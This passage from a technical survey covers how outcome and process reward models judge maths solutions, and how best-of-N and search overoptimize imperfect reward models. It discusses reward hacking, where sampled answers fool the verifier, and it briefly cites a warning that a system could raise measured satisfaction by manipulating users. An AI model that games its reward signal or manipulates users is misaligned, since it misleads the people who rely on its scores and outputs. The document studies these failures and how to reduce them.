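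Havrilla and colleagues also trained an outcome model on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to each problem. This removed the low starting scores, as every problem now started at about 0.5, but step accuracy changed by at most two points. Low starting scores therefore can't be the main reason for the misjudged steps. Balancing the data doesn't correct the score of a correct step that leads into something the policy often gets wrong, like step 1 of the ribbon solution.

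The comparison somewhat favours the stepwise model, because the same eight-rollout procedure produced both its training labels and the test labels. The model could gain accuracy by reproducing that procedure's mistakes. Havrilla and colleagues checked 257 steps from 64 GSM8K solutions by hand and agreed with 94% of the procedure's labels, so the mistakes are probably few, at least on GSM8K.

### Did better locations lead to better repairs?

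Havrilla and colleagues then trained a model to rewrite draft solutions in two ways. Global refinement uses only the problem and the draft, while local refinement also uses a marker in front of the first step that a reward model flagged.

On GSM8K drafts that were known to be wrong, local refinement with the 13-billion-parameter model fixed 26.2% when the ordinary ORM placed the marker and 28.3% when the stepwise ORM did. Global refinement, which uses no marker, fixed 28.1%. The stepwise ORM's better markers helped a little, but even with them local refinement did barely better than global refinement. One reason is that local refinement keeps the steps before the marker, even if they lead correctly toward a calculation that the policy can't do, while global refinement can start again with another approach.

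The two kinds of refinement often fixed different problems, and at least one of them succeeded on 41.2% of the wrong drafts. Using the ordinary ORM to choose among the draft, the global refinement and the local refinement raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 65%. Choosing the best of three fresh solutions did up to 9 points worse, so the gain came from more than extra sampling.

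However, little of the gain came from locating errors more accurately. At least one refinement succeeded on 41.2% of the wrong drafts when the stepwise model placed the markers, compared with 38.4% when the ordinary ORM placed them. Since 47% of the drafts were wrong, the stepwise model added at most about 1.3 points to overall accuracy, even if the final choice was always right.

In an appendix, Havrilla and colleagues also tested the intermediate scores by finding the step with the highest ORM score, rather than the first error, and having the model rewrite everything after it. If the scores were accurate, the policy would have its best chance of reaching a correct answer from that step. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this method fixed 14% of wrong drafts, compared with 21% for local refinement guided by the stepwise ORM. The researchers conclude that the intermediate scores are fairly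 noisy on test problems.

Selection bias probably contributed, but the experiment changed both the reward model and the revision strategy. Returning to the most promising point may work less well than returning to the first error. Using rollouts to choose the point at test time would separate the two explanations.

### Labelling a step good if any rollout succeeds

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls the stepwise ORM's rule hard estimation. Soft estimation uses the success rate instead. If a step's true value is $v$ and the policy writes $K$ independent rollouts, the hard label is 1 with probability

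$$1-(1-v)^K.$$

| True value after the step | Labelled good, 1 rollout | Labelled good, 8 rollouts | Labelled good, 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

As the number of rollouts grows, any step from which the policy can succeed becomes more likely to get a label of 1, so the label approaches the optimal value, as Havrilla and colleagues intended. Sound but difficult steps are then underrated less often, but mistakes are more often labelled as good steps because a rollout succeeded by luck. With eight rollouts, a mistake gets a label of 1 57% of the time if the policy still reaches the right answer one time in ten, whether by recovering or by guessing.

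In the ribbon solution, eight rollouts give the correct step 1 a good label 83% of the time and the wrong step 2 a good label 34% of the time. This gap is 50 points, while the steps' values differ by only 15. Many more rollouts would narrow the gap. With 32, the figures are 99.9% and 81%. Eight or nine rollouts separate these two steps best, but the best number depends on how often the policy succeeds after sound reasoning and how often it recovers from errors.

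A model that predicts these labels perfectly gives a score of 0.5 when the true value is about 0.083, since $1-(1-0.083)^8 \approx 0.5$. If both models were perfect, the stepwise ORM with a cut-off of 0.5 would flag the same steps as an ordinary ORM with a cut-off of 0.083. Lowering the ordinary ORM's cut-off might therefore provide some of the stepwise ORM's advantage without rollouts. Real networks may still benefit from the new labels, because ordinary training puts little weight on distinguishing a value of 0.05 from one of 0.20.

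Havrilla and colleagues also cleaned up the labels by keeping only rollouts that used the earlier intermediate results, which removes some lucky successes. They balanced good and bad labels at each solution length, because otherwise the model could do well by predicting that early steps are good and late ones bad. They also relabelled every step before a good step as good. This makes sense if the policy happened to miss a solution when continuing from an earlier step, but it fails when a later step corrects an earlier mistake. In the ribbon example, it would label the mistake at step 2 as good because step 3 is labelled good.

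Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on a larger scale, using eight rollouts per step. Requiring more than one success made their models worse, both at finding errors and at choosing answers. But models trained on hard and soft labels scored the same at finding errors, 40.2 out of 100 on the ProcessBench test. Hard labels did much better only after the team removed solutions where a language model judge disagreed with the rollouts about where the error was. *SCAN* (2025) uses the same any-success rule and attributes its mislabelled steps mainly to the limits of the model that writes the rollouts.

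### Agreement with human judgements of steps

Despite these results, an earlier DeepMind experiment is evidence that outcome training teaches a model something about individual steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained reward models from a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 162 validation solutions, which contained 913 steps in total. The outcome-trained model agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

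Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognizing a correct step is easier for the network than checking the final answer by working it out. But a perfect value function could also agree with human labels more often than with outcome labels. Suppose the policy succeeds 75% of the time after sound reasoning and 5% after a mistake. With a cut-off of 0.5, the value function would agree with every human label. After sound steps, it would agree with only 75% of the outcome labels, because the other 25% of solutions go wrong later. The result therefore shows that value and correctness were close for this policy on these problems, not that the network had learned correctness instead of value.

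The team also measured the trace error rate, which is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. In one example, a character changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly finds six masks a day, then writes that there are "2 days in a day", multiplies by two and gets the right answer, 12.

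The table shows both kinds of error. Some policies started from a model trained to imitate human solutions, and others from a model given only five worked examples in its prompt.

| Starting policy | Reinforcement learning | Method of choosing from 96 answers | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Imitation | None | ORM | 4.4% | 14.8% |
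| Imitation | None | Process reward model | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Prompted | Final answers | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Prompted | Final answers | ORM | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Prompted | ORM scores | ORM | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Imitation | Final answers | ORM | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Imitation | ORM scores | ORM | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Imitation | Process scores | Process reward model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

Choosing answers by ORM score reduced the imitation policy's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. This rate counts only solutions with correct answers, so the ORM must have tended to score sound reasoning higher than flawed reasoning.

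For reinforcement learning, the team repeatedly sampled 96 solutions per problem and fine-tuned the policy on the ones it kept. Final-answer training kept solutions with correct answers, ORM training kept the solution with the highest score, and process training chose the best of 96 candidates at every step. Starting from the prompted model, ORM training gave a trace error of 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for final-answer training. ORM training also gave a lower final-answer error when the policy wrote a single answer by always taking the most likely token. That error was 31.5%, compared with 36.4% for final-answer training. For policies that started from imitation, it was 31.2% after ORM training, 35.0% after final-answer training and 34.4% after process training.

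These differences in trace error are uncertain. The team annotated 200 solutions per policy, and the 12.4% is an average over annotators who often disagreed. The figure would be 2.1% if both had to see an error and 22.8% if one was enough. Some of the improvement may also come from keeping fewer solutions. For the prompted model, final-answer training kept every solution with a correct answer, while ORM training kept only one in 96.

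Uesato and colleagues warn that the agreement with human labels may be specific to maths, where wrong reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. In other domains, a system can improve the measured outcome by behaving badly, for example by manipulating users into reporting higher satisfaction.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

GSM8K is a favourable case even within maths. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models and had annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise mark the first error, if any, in each. They kept a solution only if three annotators agreed and discarded about 30%, so borderline cases are probably rarer in the benchmark than among ordinary solutions. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share containing an error was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.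 The last two consist of competition problems up to olympiad level.

On the hardest set, about half of the solutions with a good outcome label contain a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues tested several models on such solutions. On Omni-MATH, a model trained on the Math-Shepherd rollout labels found the error in 1.2% of them. A model trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels, found it in 28.2%, and their best 7-billion-parameter model found it in 56.0%.

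### Results on ProcessBench

A model's ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean $F_1 = 2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ is its accuracy at locating the first error in flawed solutions and $b$ is its accuracy at recognizing fully correct ones. A model that never flags an error scores zero. The table gives averages over the four problem sets, out of 100.

| Base model | Training labels | F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
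| Llama-3.1-8B | Outcomes, Nikulkov's method | 44.9 | Nikulkov |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math-Shepherd rollouts | 28.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zhang and colleagues' rollouts | 40.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Judgements by a language model | 46.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels | 56.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rollouts and judge in agreement | 73.5 | Zhang and colleagues |

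*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports a score of 27.7 for another rollout-trained model, so the low scores for rollout labels are not limited to one team.

The results depend strongly on problem difficulty, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues' model trained on hard rollout labels scored 77.0, and the one trained on human labels scored 68.2. On Omni-MATH, the rollout-trained model scored only 20.2, against 44.3 for the human-trained one. It was too strict, accepting 41.9% of the fully correct solutions, while the human-trained model accepted 86.1%. Havrilla and colleagues described the same failure, in which a model flags errors in valid solutions to problems that are hard for its data policy. The model trained on Math-Shepherd, whose labels also come from rollouts, was instead too lenient. It accepted 95.0% of correct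 Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors.

Two papers from 2026 get more out of outcome labels by no longer copying them to every step. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the assumption that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong. Their network gives each prefix a probability $p_t$ of containing an error and combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

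$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

The outcome label trains only $\hat p$, which gives more weight to steps with higher error probabilities but some weight to every step. If four prefixes have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.5, while $\hat p$ is 0.65 at α = 1 and 0.89 at α = 0.2. When trained with only the highest probability, the network learned to make a useful prediction just at the last step.

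This method scored 40.2 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 37.6 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 27.8 and 21.8 for Math-Shepherd's rollout labels on the same base models. Jia and colleagues chose α using ProcessBench's MATH problems, which gives the method a slight advantage. They also prove that if α is small enough, the best possible scores are the true step labels. The proof assumes that sound prefixes don't appear almost only in failed solutions. This assumption does not hold when the policy nearly always fails, and on Omni-MATH the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 19.9.

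Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for repairs. For each step, their model estimates a probability $b_t$ that the step breaks sound reasoning and a probability $c_t$ that it repairs unsound reasoning. The probability $g_t$ that the reasoning is sound after step $t$ is then

$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,c_t,$$

starting from $g_0 = 1$. With plausible estimates for the ribbon solution, $g_t$ would be about 0.95 after step 1, 0.10 after step 2 and 0.90 after step 3. The difficulty of the division doesn't enter into it.

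They trained versions of this model and two simpler ones from Qwen3-4B:

| Training labels | Method | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Outcome copied to every step | 37.6 |
| Outcomes | Break and repair | 56.2 |
| Human step labels | Separate judgement of each step | 56.6 |
| Human step labels | Break and repair | 58.3 |
| Both | Break and repair | 65.8 |

With outcome labels alone, the break-and-repair model came within half a point of the ordinary model trained on human step labels. These outcome labels were unusually clean, however, because a 72-billion-parameter reward model had filtered out doubtful solutions, including some that reached correct answers by wrong reasoning. Similarly, when Jia and colleagues labelled whole solutions by whether a human had found an error anywhere in them, their method nearly matched training on the individual step labels. Both results suggest that ordinary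 outcome models find errors poorly mainly because their labels are misleading and are copied to every step, and less because they lack step labels.

It is less clear that Gan and colleagues' model learns to recognize breaks and repairs. At the median step, raising $g_{t-1}$ from 0 to 1 would raise $g_t$ by only 0.09. For a step that almost certainly breaks nothing, this implies a repair probability of around 0.9, as if an ordinary correct step fixed whatever was wrong before it. The network seems to score each prefix mostly independently of the previous score.

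In both methods, the scores for unfinished solutions no longer estimate the policy's chance of success, so a developer who needs that estimate still needs a value model. If the goal is only to find errors, a general reasoning model may work better. Zhang and colleagues prompted OpenAI's o1-mini to check solutions step by step, and it scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for their own 72-billion-parameter process reward model.

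## Picking the best of many complete answers

Best-of-N is the simplest use of an outcome reward model. A program samples N complete answers to a problem, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one. Cobbe and colleagues trained 6-billion-parameter models that, by choosing from 100 answers this way, slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered each problem once.

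Errors in the reward model's scores don't affect which answer is picked if they leave the ranking unchanged. But the top-scoring answer tends to be one that the model overrates, and this tendency grows with the number of answers, N.

### Why the winning score is too high

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate.

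In the earlier example of 100 equally good solutions, no error could exceed 0.1, so the overestimate couldn't either. Normally distributed errors have no such limit. If every solution has a true value of 0.5 and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of three estimates averages 0.585, the highest of ten about 0.65, and the highest of 100 about 0.75.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ its estimate. Let $c$ be the chosen option and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

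$$\tilde v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \tilde v_c - v_b \;\ge\; \tilde v_b - v_b.$$

The first step holds because no option is worth more than $b$, and the second because $c$ has the highest estimate. The right side averages zero because the estimate for $b$ is unbiased, so the left side, the disappointment, averages zero or more.

The proof assumes that the estimates for an option of a given value average out to that value. Training instead pushes an outcome reward model toward calibration. If its scores were calibrated separately for every problem, the winner's score would equal its chance of being correct, so there would be no disappointment. Smith and Winkler seek the same property by combining each estimate with a prior expectation, but Ben-Haim points out that it is hard to know what prior to use.

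A reward model's scores can be calibrated across a whole set of problems and still be too high for the answers that get picked. Suppose half the problems are easy, and every answer to them is correct and scores 0.9. The other half are too hard for the policy, so every answer is wrong, but one in nine still scores 0.9 and the rest score 0. Exactly 90% of the answers that score 0.9 are correct, so a calibration test on single answers finds no error. But among 100 answers to a hard problem, at least one will almost certainly score 0.9. Nearly every problem's highest-scoring answer therefore has a score of 0.9, but only half of these answers are correct.

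### When more samples help and when they hurt

An overrated winner can still be a good choice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a score that equals the true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

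Suppose quality averages 0.5, and quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 0.1. When a score is above 0.5, on average half of the excess is then due to quality and half to noise. The best-scoring of ten answers has an average score of 0.72 and an average quality of 0.61. For the best-scoring of 100, the averages are 0.85 and 0.68. The overestimate grows from 0.11 to 0.18, but the quality of the chosen answer also rises.

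More samples become harmful when the errors are rare but large, or when some kinds of answers have noisier scores than others. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers to a problem are correct and score 0.95. Another 0.8% are wrong but fool the model into giving them a score of 1. The remaining 79.2% are wrong and score 0. Best-of-N succeeds if the sample contains a correct answer and no misleading one, which has the probability

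$$0.992^N - 0.792^N.$$

| Samples | Accuracy | Average winning score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The chance of drawing at least one misleading answer rises from 8% with 10 samples to 96% with 400. The winning score keeps rising too, so it doesn't reveal the problem. A test on single answers wouldn't reveal it either, because the mean squared error there is only 0.0085.

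The best number of samples also differs between problems. On a problem where 1% of the answers are correct and 0.02% are misleading, accuracy peaks at 0.91 with about 390 samples. With 15 samples, the best number for the first problem, accuracy would be 0.14. Using 390 samples on the first problem would give an accuracy of 0.04.

### The rise and fall in experiments

Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy decline beyond 400 samples per problem, which fits this pattern. They attribute the decline to the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They mostly used 100 samples, which gave most of the benefit with a moderate amount of compute. Their curve averages over the test problems, so accuracy on many individual problems may have peaked well before 400.

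Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization of preference reward models in the study that later work usually starts from. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy's responses for the proxy's score and recorded how the gold score changed.

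They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from that of the original policy. For best-of-N it depends only on the number of samples:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the change in gold score for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning with PPO:

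$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The coefficients α and β describe the benefit and the damage from optimization, and their values differ between the two methods. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

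The decline after the peak is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. If the gold score peaked at 400 samples, the formula implies that 60,000 samples would still keep about 83% of the peak gain. The collapse in the worked example is much faster because that example has a single problem with a fixed share of misleading answers.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but didn't overoptimize more. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the results, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score.

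Later work extended the formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the scaling law as a variable. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, their law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. All these results concern preference models, so the coefficients may not carry over to outcome reward models.

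### Choosing the number of samples

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much a developer can lose by relying on an imperfect reward model. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the model's mean squared error on the policy's ordinary answers. Best-of-N can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it was before, so the mean squared error on the chosen answers is at most $N\varepsilon^2$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss compared with a better policy is, up to a constant factor, at most

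$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term accounts for the risk that none of the samples is good, which shrinks as N grows, and the second accounts for the risk of choosing an overrated answer, which grows with N. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the ratio of an answer's probability under the better policy to its probability under the original policy, averaged over the better policy's answers.

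Coverage is simple when answers are either right or wrong. A policy that produced only the correct answers from the worked example, in their original proportions, would make each one five times as likely, so $C$ is 5. Because the factor is the same for every correct answer, a stronger theorem applies, and the recommended number of samples is about $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This is 12 in the example, close to the true optimum of 15.

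If the factor varies widely between answers, as it may with graded quality, best-of-N can be inefficient even with the best N. Its loss then shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ instead of $\varepsilon$, so the root mean squared error must fall by a factor of 2.8 instead of 2 to halve the loss. Huang and colleagues also note that a developer may be unable to tell where the decline begins for a particular prompt.

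*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes HedgeTune, a method for finding the N at which the expected true reward peaks. HedgeTune takes a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards, ranks them by proxy score, and calculates this N. It requires true rewards only for this one-time calibration, and they could come from a slower, more reliable judge.

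HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the expected true reward either moves in one direction as N grows or has exactly one turning point. The paper calls this the inevitability of reward hacking, but the theorem also allows for steady improvement. As stated, for any bounded true reward, it is also too strong. Suppose the lowest-scoring 50% of answers are correct, the next 40% wrong, the next 9% correct and the top 1% wrong. The accuracy of best-of-N is then

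$$0.5^N + 0.99^N - 0.9^N.$$

Accuracy falls from 0.59 with one sample to 0.37 with three, rises to 0.71 with 25, and falls back to 0.37 with 100. The curve has at most one peak if the true reward rises and then falls as the score increases, which is more plausible for a useful reward model. A developer can check for multiple peaks by plotting accuracy against the number of samples, N, before trusting a calculated optimum.

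Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer selection rule, which returns answer $i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s_i}$, where $s_i$ is its score. A small λ makes the choice nearly random, and a large one makes it nearly the same as best-of-N. In an artificial test, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With the best λ, the soft rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. In tests with trained proxies, some proxies' scores conflicted with the gold model's so consistently that the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scores.

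### Voting and ensembles

Cutting N is the remedy that takes the least compute, but it discards correct answers along with misleading ones. Voting uses more of the sampled answers. Cobbe and colleagues gained accuracy by taking the most common final answer among the top-scoring solutions. Letting the top three to five vote worked best with 100 samples, and letting about the top 30 vote worked best with 3,200.

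In the worked example, 100 samples contain about 20 correct answers and usually no more than two misleading ones. A vote among the top five is therefore right at least 95% of the time, even if the misleading answers all agree. Best-of-N is right 45% of the time with the same samples and never exceeds 86%.

Weighted voting adds up the scores of the samples that reach each final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose 20 of 100 samples are correct and score 0.8 each, 40 share the same wrong answer and score 0.3 each, one has a different wrong answer and scores 0.99, and the rest are wrong in different ways. Best-of-N returns the wrong answer that scored 0.99, and a simple majority vote returns the common wrong answer. Weighted voting returns the correct answer, which has a total of 16 against 12 for the common wrong one.

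Weighted voting depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If a recalibration raised the score of 0.3 to 0.5 and left the score of 0.8 unchanged, the common wrong answer would win by 20 to 16. Neither kind of voting helps with essays, proofs or other outputs that rarely match exactly.

An ensemble trains several reward models, for example from different random starting points, and combines their scores. If the combined score is the lowest of them, a wrong answer needs a high score from every model to win. If only a quarter of the misleading answers in the worked example got high scores from every model, accuracy with 100 samples would rise from 0.45 to 0.82. With 400 samples it would fall back to 0.45, so the ensemble would delay the decline without preventing it. If all the models overrated the same answers, the ensemble would not help.

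Training and scoring take more compute as the number of models grows. Khalaf and colleagues list ensembles among the remedies that earlier researchers tried "to varying success". Qiao and colleagues later tested a cautious way of combining several outputs, which brought a small gain.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble is a form of pessimism, which means ranking options by a cautious estimate instead of the best guess. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) analyse pessimism for offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed dataset and can't try out its choices.

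Suppose one action succeeds 80% of the time, and the dataset contains 100 attempts at it. Twenty other actions each succeed half the time, and the dataset contains four attempts at each. In about 72% of such datasets, at least one of the twenty has succeeded all four times. A program that picks the action with the highest observed success rate will then choose one of those twenty, and its expected reward will be 0.3 lower than if it had chosen the first action.

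The pessimistic program first subtracts a margin of error from each estimate. With a margin of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ attempts, it subtracts 0.1 from the well-tested action and 0.5 from the others. The well-tested action ends up with about 0.7, while none of the others can exceed 0.5.

The general argument takes one line. Let $r(y)$ be the true reward of option $y$, $\hat r(y)$ its estimate and $\Gamma(y)$ its margin of error. Suppose every estimate is within its margin, and let $y$ be the option with the highest $\hat r - \Gamma$. Then for the best option $y^*$,

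$$r(y) \;\ge\; \hat r(y) - \Gamma(y) \;\ge\; \hat r(y^*) - \Gamma(y^*) \;\ge\; r(y^*) - 2\Gamma(y^*).$$

The program therefore loses at most twice the margin of the best option, or 0.2 in the example, however uncertain the other estimates are. By the same reasoning, a program that picks the highest unadjusted estimate can lose up to $\Gamma(y^*) + \Gamma(y)$, where $y$ is the option it picks, and it tends to pick options with large margins. Jin and colleagues prove a corresponding result for sequences of decisions, where the margins add up along the best policy's path.

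An outcome reward model doesn't provide a reliable margin for each answer. Huang and colleagues avoid the need for one by limiting how strongly selection can favour any answer. Let $w(y)$ be the factor by which a selection rule changes the probability of answer $y$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the selected answers satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{selected}}\,|\hat r - r| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\varepsilon^2}.$$

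A rule that concentrates on a few rare answers has a large average $w^2$, so it can suffer large errors even if the reward model is accurate on ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues choose the rule that maximizes the expected score minus a penalty proportional to this average. The solution is

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0, \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty and λ makes the weights average 1. The program estimates λ from N sampled answers. It then goes through the answers one by one, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight and returns the first one it accepts.

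In the worked example, the misleading answers score slightly higher than the correct ones, so each gets slightly more weight, but correct answers outnumber them 25 to 1. With β = 0.04, close to the theoretically recommended value, the rule picks a correct answer about 95% of the time once there are enough samples, and drawing more doesn't lower that rate. Accuracy falls to about 35% at β = 1, where the rule hardly uses the scores, and 58% at β = 0.001, where it relies on them too much.

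Huang and colleagues prove that with a suitable β the loss is at most a constant times $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, and that no method can guarantee a better rate. But the right β depends on the coverage $C$ and the reward model's error $\varepsilon$, so a developer has to estimate these or tune β.

They compared the rule with best-of-N on answers by Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, using four ready-made reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer.

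| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The clearest difference is for the smallest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N did worse than a single answer and pessimism prevented this drop. Most of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it used the best β for each case, while best-of-N always used 8,192 samples. Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because the answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N is already close to optimal in that case.

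### Outcome and process models as judges of answers

A developer can also try to reduce the errors themselves by using a different kind of reward model. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of outcome model and two kinds of process model, using the same base models and training procedure. In each pair, one kind output only scores, while the other wrote out a check of the solution before giving its verdict. The score-only outcome model made one prediction for the whole solution instead of one per token, a difference that matters little when choosing among finished answers.

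In maths, where the process models were trained on human step labels, the score-only process model picked better answers than the score-only outcome model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, that outcome model did worse than majority voting. The outcome model that wrote out its checks did best, slightly ahead of the process model that also wrote out its checks.

The order changed on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions from 14 fields including law, health and history. The two score-only models were about equal, the process model with written checks fell behind, and the outcome model with written checks did best overall. It also did best on a set of graduate-level science questions outside the training data.

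Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that process models wrongly reject more solutions as the solutions get longer. If a process model wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and one rejected step is enough to reject the solution, it will reject 10% of correct five-step solutions and 45% of correct 30-step ones. An outcome model scores the whole solution once, whatever its length. The second is that process models do badly on solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, which make up 15.3% of ProcessBench. Lee and colleagues treat these as recoveries from mistakes, but some probably reached the right answer by flawed reasoning, which a process model is meant to reject.

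The reported correlations between solution length and the gain over majority voting are weaker evidence. Across the 14 fields, the correlation was −0.61 for the process model with written checks, −0.06 for the score-only process model, and 0.32 and 0.40 for the two outcome models. With only 14 fields, the last three correlations could easily be chance.

The other explanation is label quality. Outcome labels on MMLU-Pro come from an answer key, while a 70-billion-parameter language model wrote the step labels. When Lee and colleagues flipped step labels in the maths data, the accuracy of the score-only process model dropped sharply. The comparison shows which model works better with the labels that are practical to get in these fields, and clean step labels might reverse the result. *ContextPRM* (2025) reports consistent gains outside maths from a process model that learns whether the steps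 follow logically from one another, instead of whether each is correct, which suggests that scoring steps isn't itself the weakness.

Lee and colleagues took solutions with a wrong step and a right answer, kept the final step, and replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The outcome models judged these altered solutions much less accurately, so their judgments depended on the intermediate steps and weren't simply based on recognizing memorized answers.

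Written checks are slow. The outcome model that used them averaged ten checks per solution and took 0.057 seconds to judge each solution, about 114 times as long as the 0.0005 seconds the score-only models took.

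## Steering a step-by-step search

Best-of-N writes every solution to the end, including those that go wrong in the first line. A search scores unfinished solutions, drops the low-scoring ones and uses its computation to continue the others. The reward model's errors do more harm in a search, because the search uses the scores at every step, rather than once on finished answers, and usually can't return to a prefix it has dropped.

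### Value-guided beam search

Yu and colleagues used their outcome reward model to guide a beam search, which extends several prefixes in parallel. The developer chooses the number of candidates $K$, the beam size $b$ and the maximum number of steps.

1. Sample $K$ first steps from the policy.
2. Score each of the resulting prefixes with the reward model.
3. Keep the $b$ prefixes with the highest scores and discard the rest.
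4. Sample $K/b$ next steps for each kept prefix, which gives $K$ new candidates.
5. Score the new candidates and again keep the best $b$.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until every kept solution is finished or the search reaches the maximum number of steps.
7. Return the solution with the highest final score.

With $K = 20$ and $b = 5$, the program samples four continuations of each of five prefixes at every step. The policy generates about as much text as it would for 20 complete solutions, whatever the beam size $b$. At $b = K$ the search discards nothing before the end, so it is the same as best-of-N. At $b = 1$ it keeps only one prefix after every step.

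### Why step correctness is not enough

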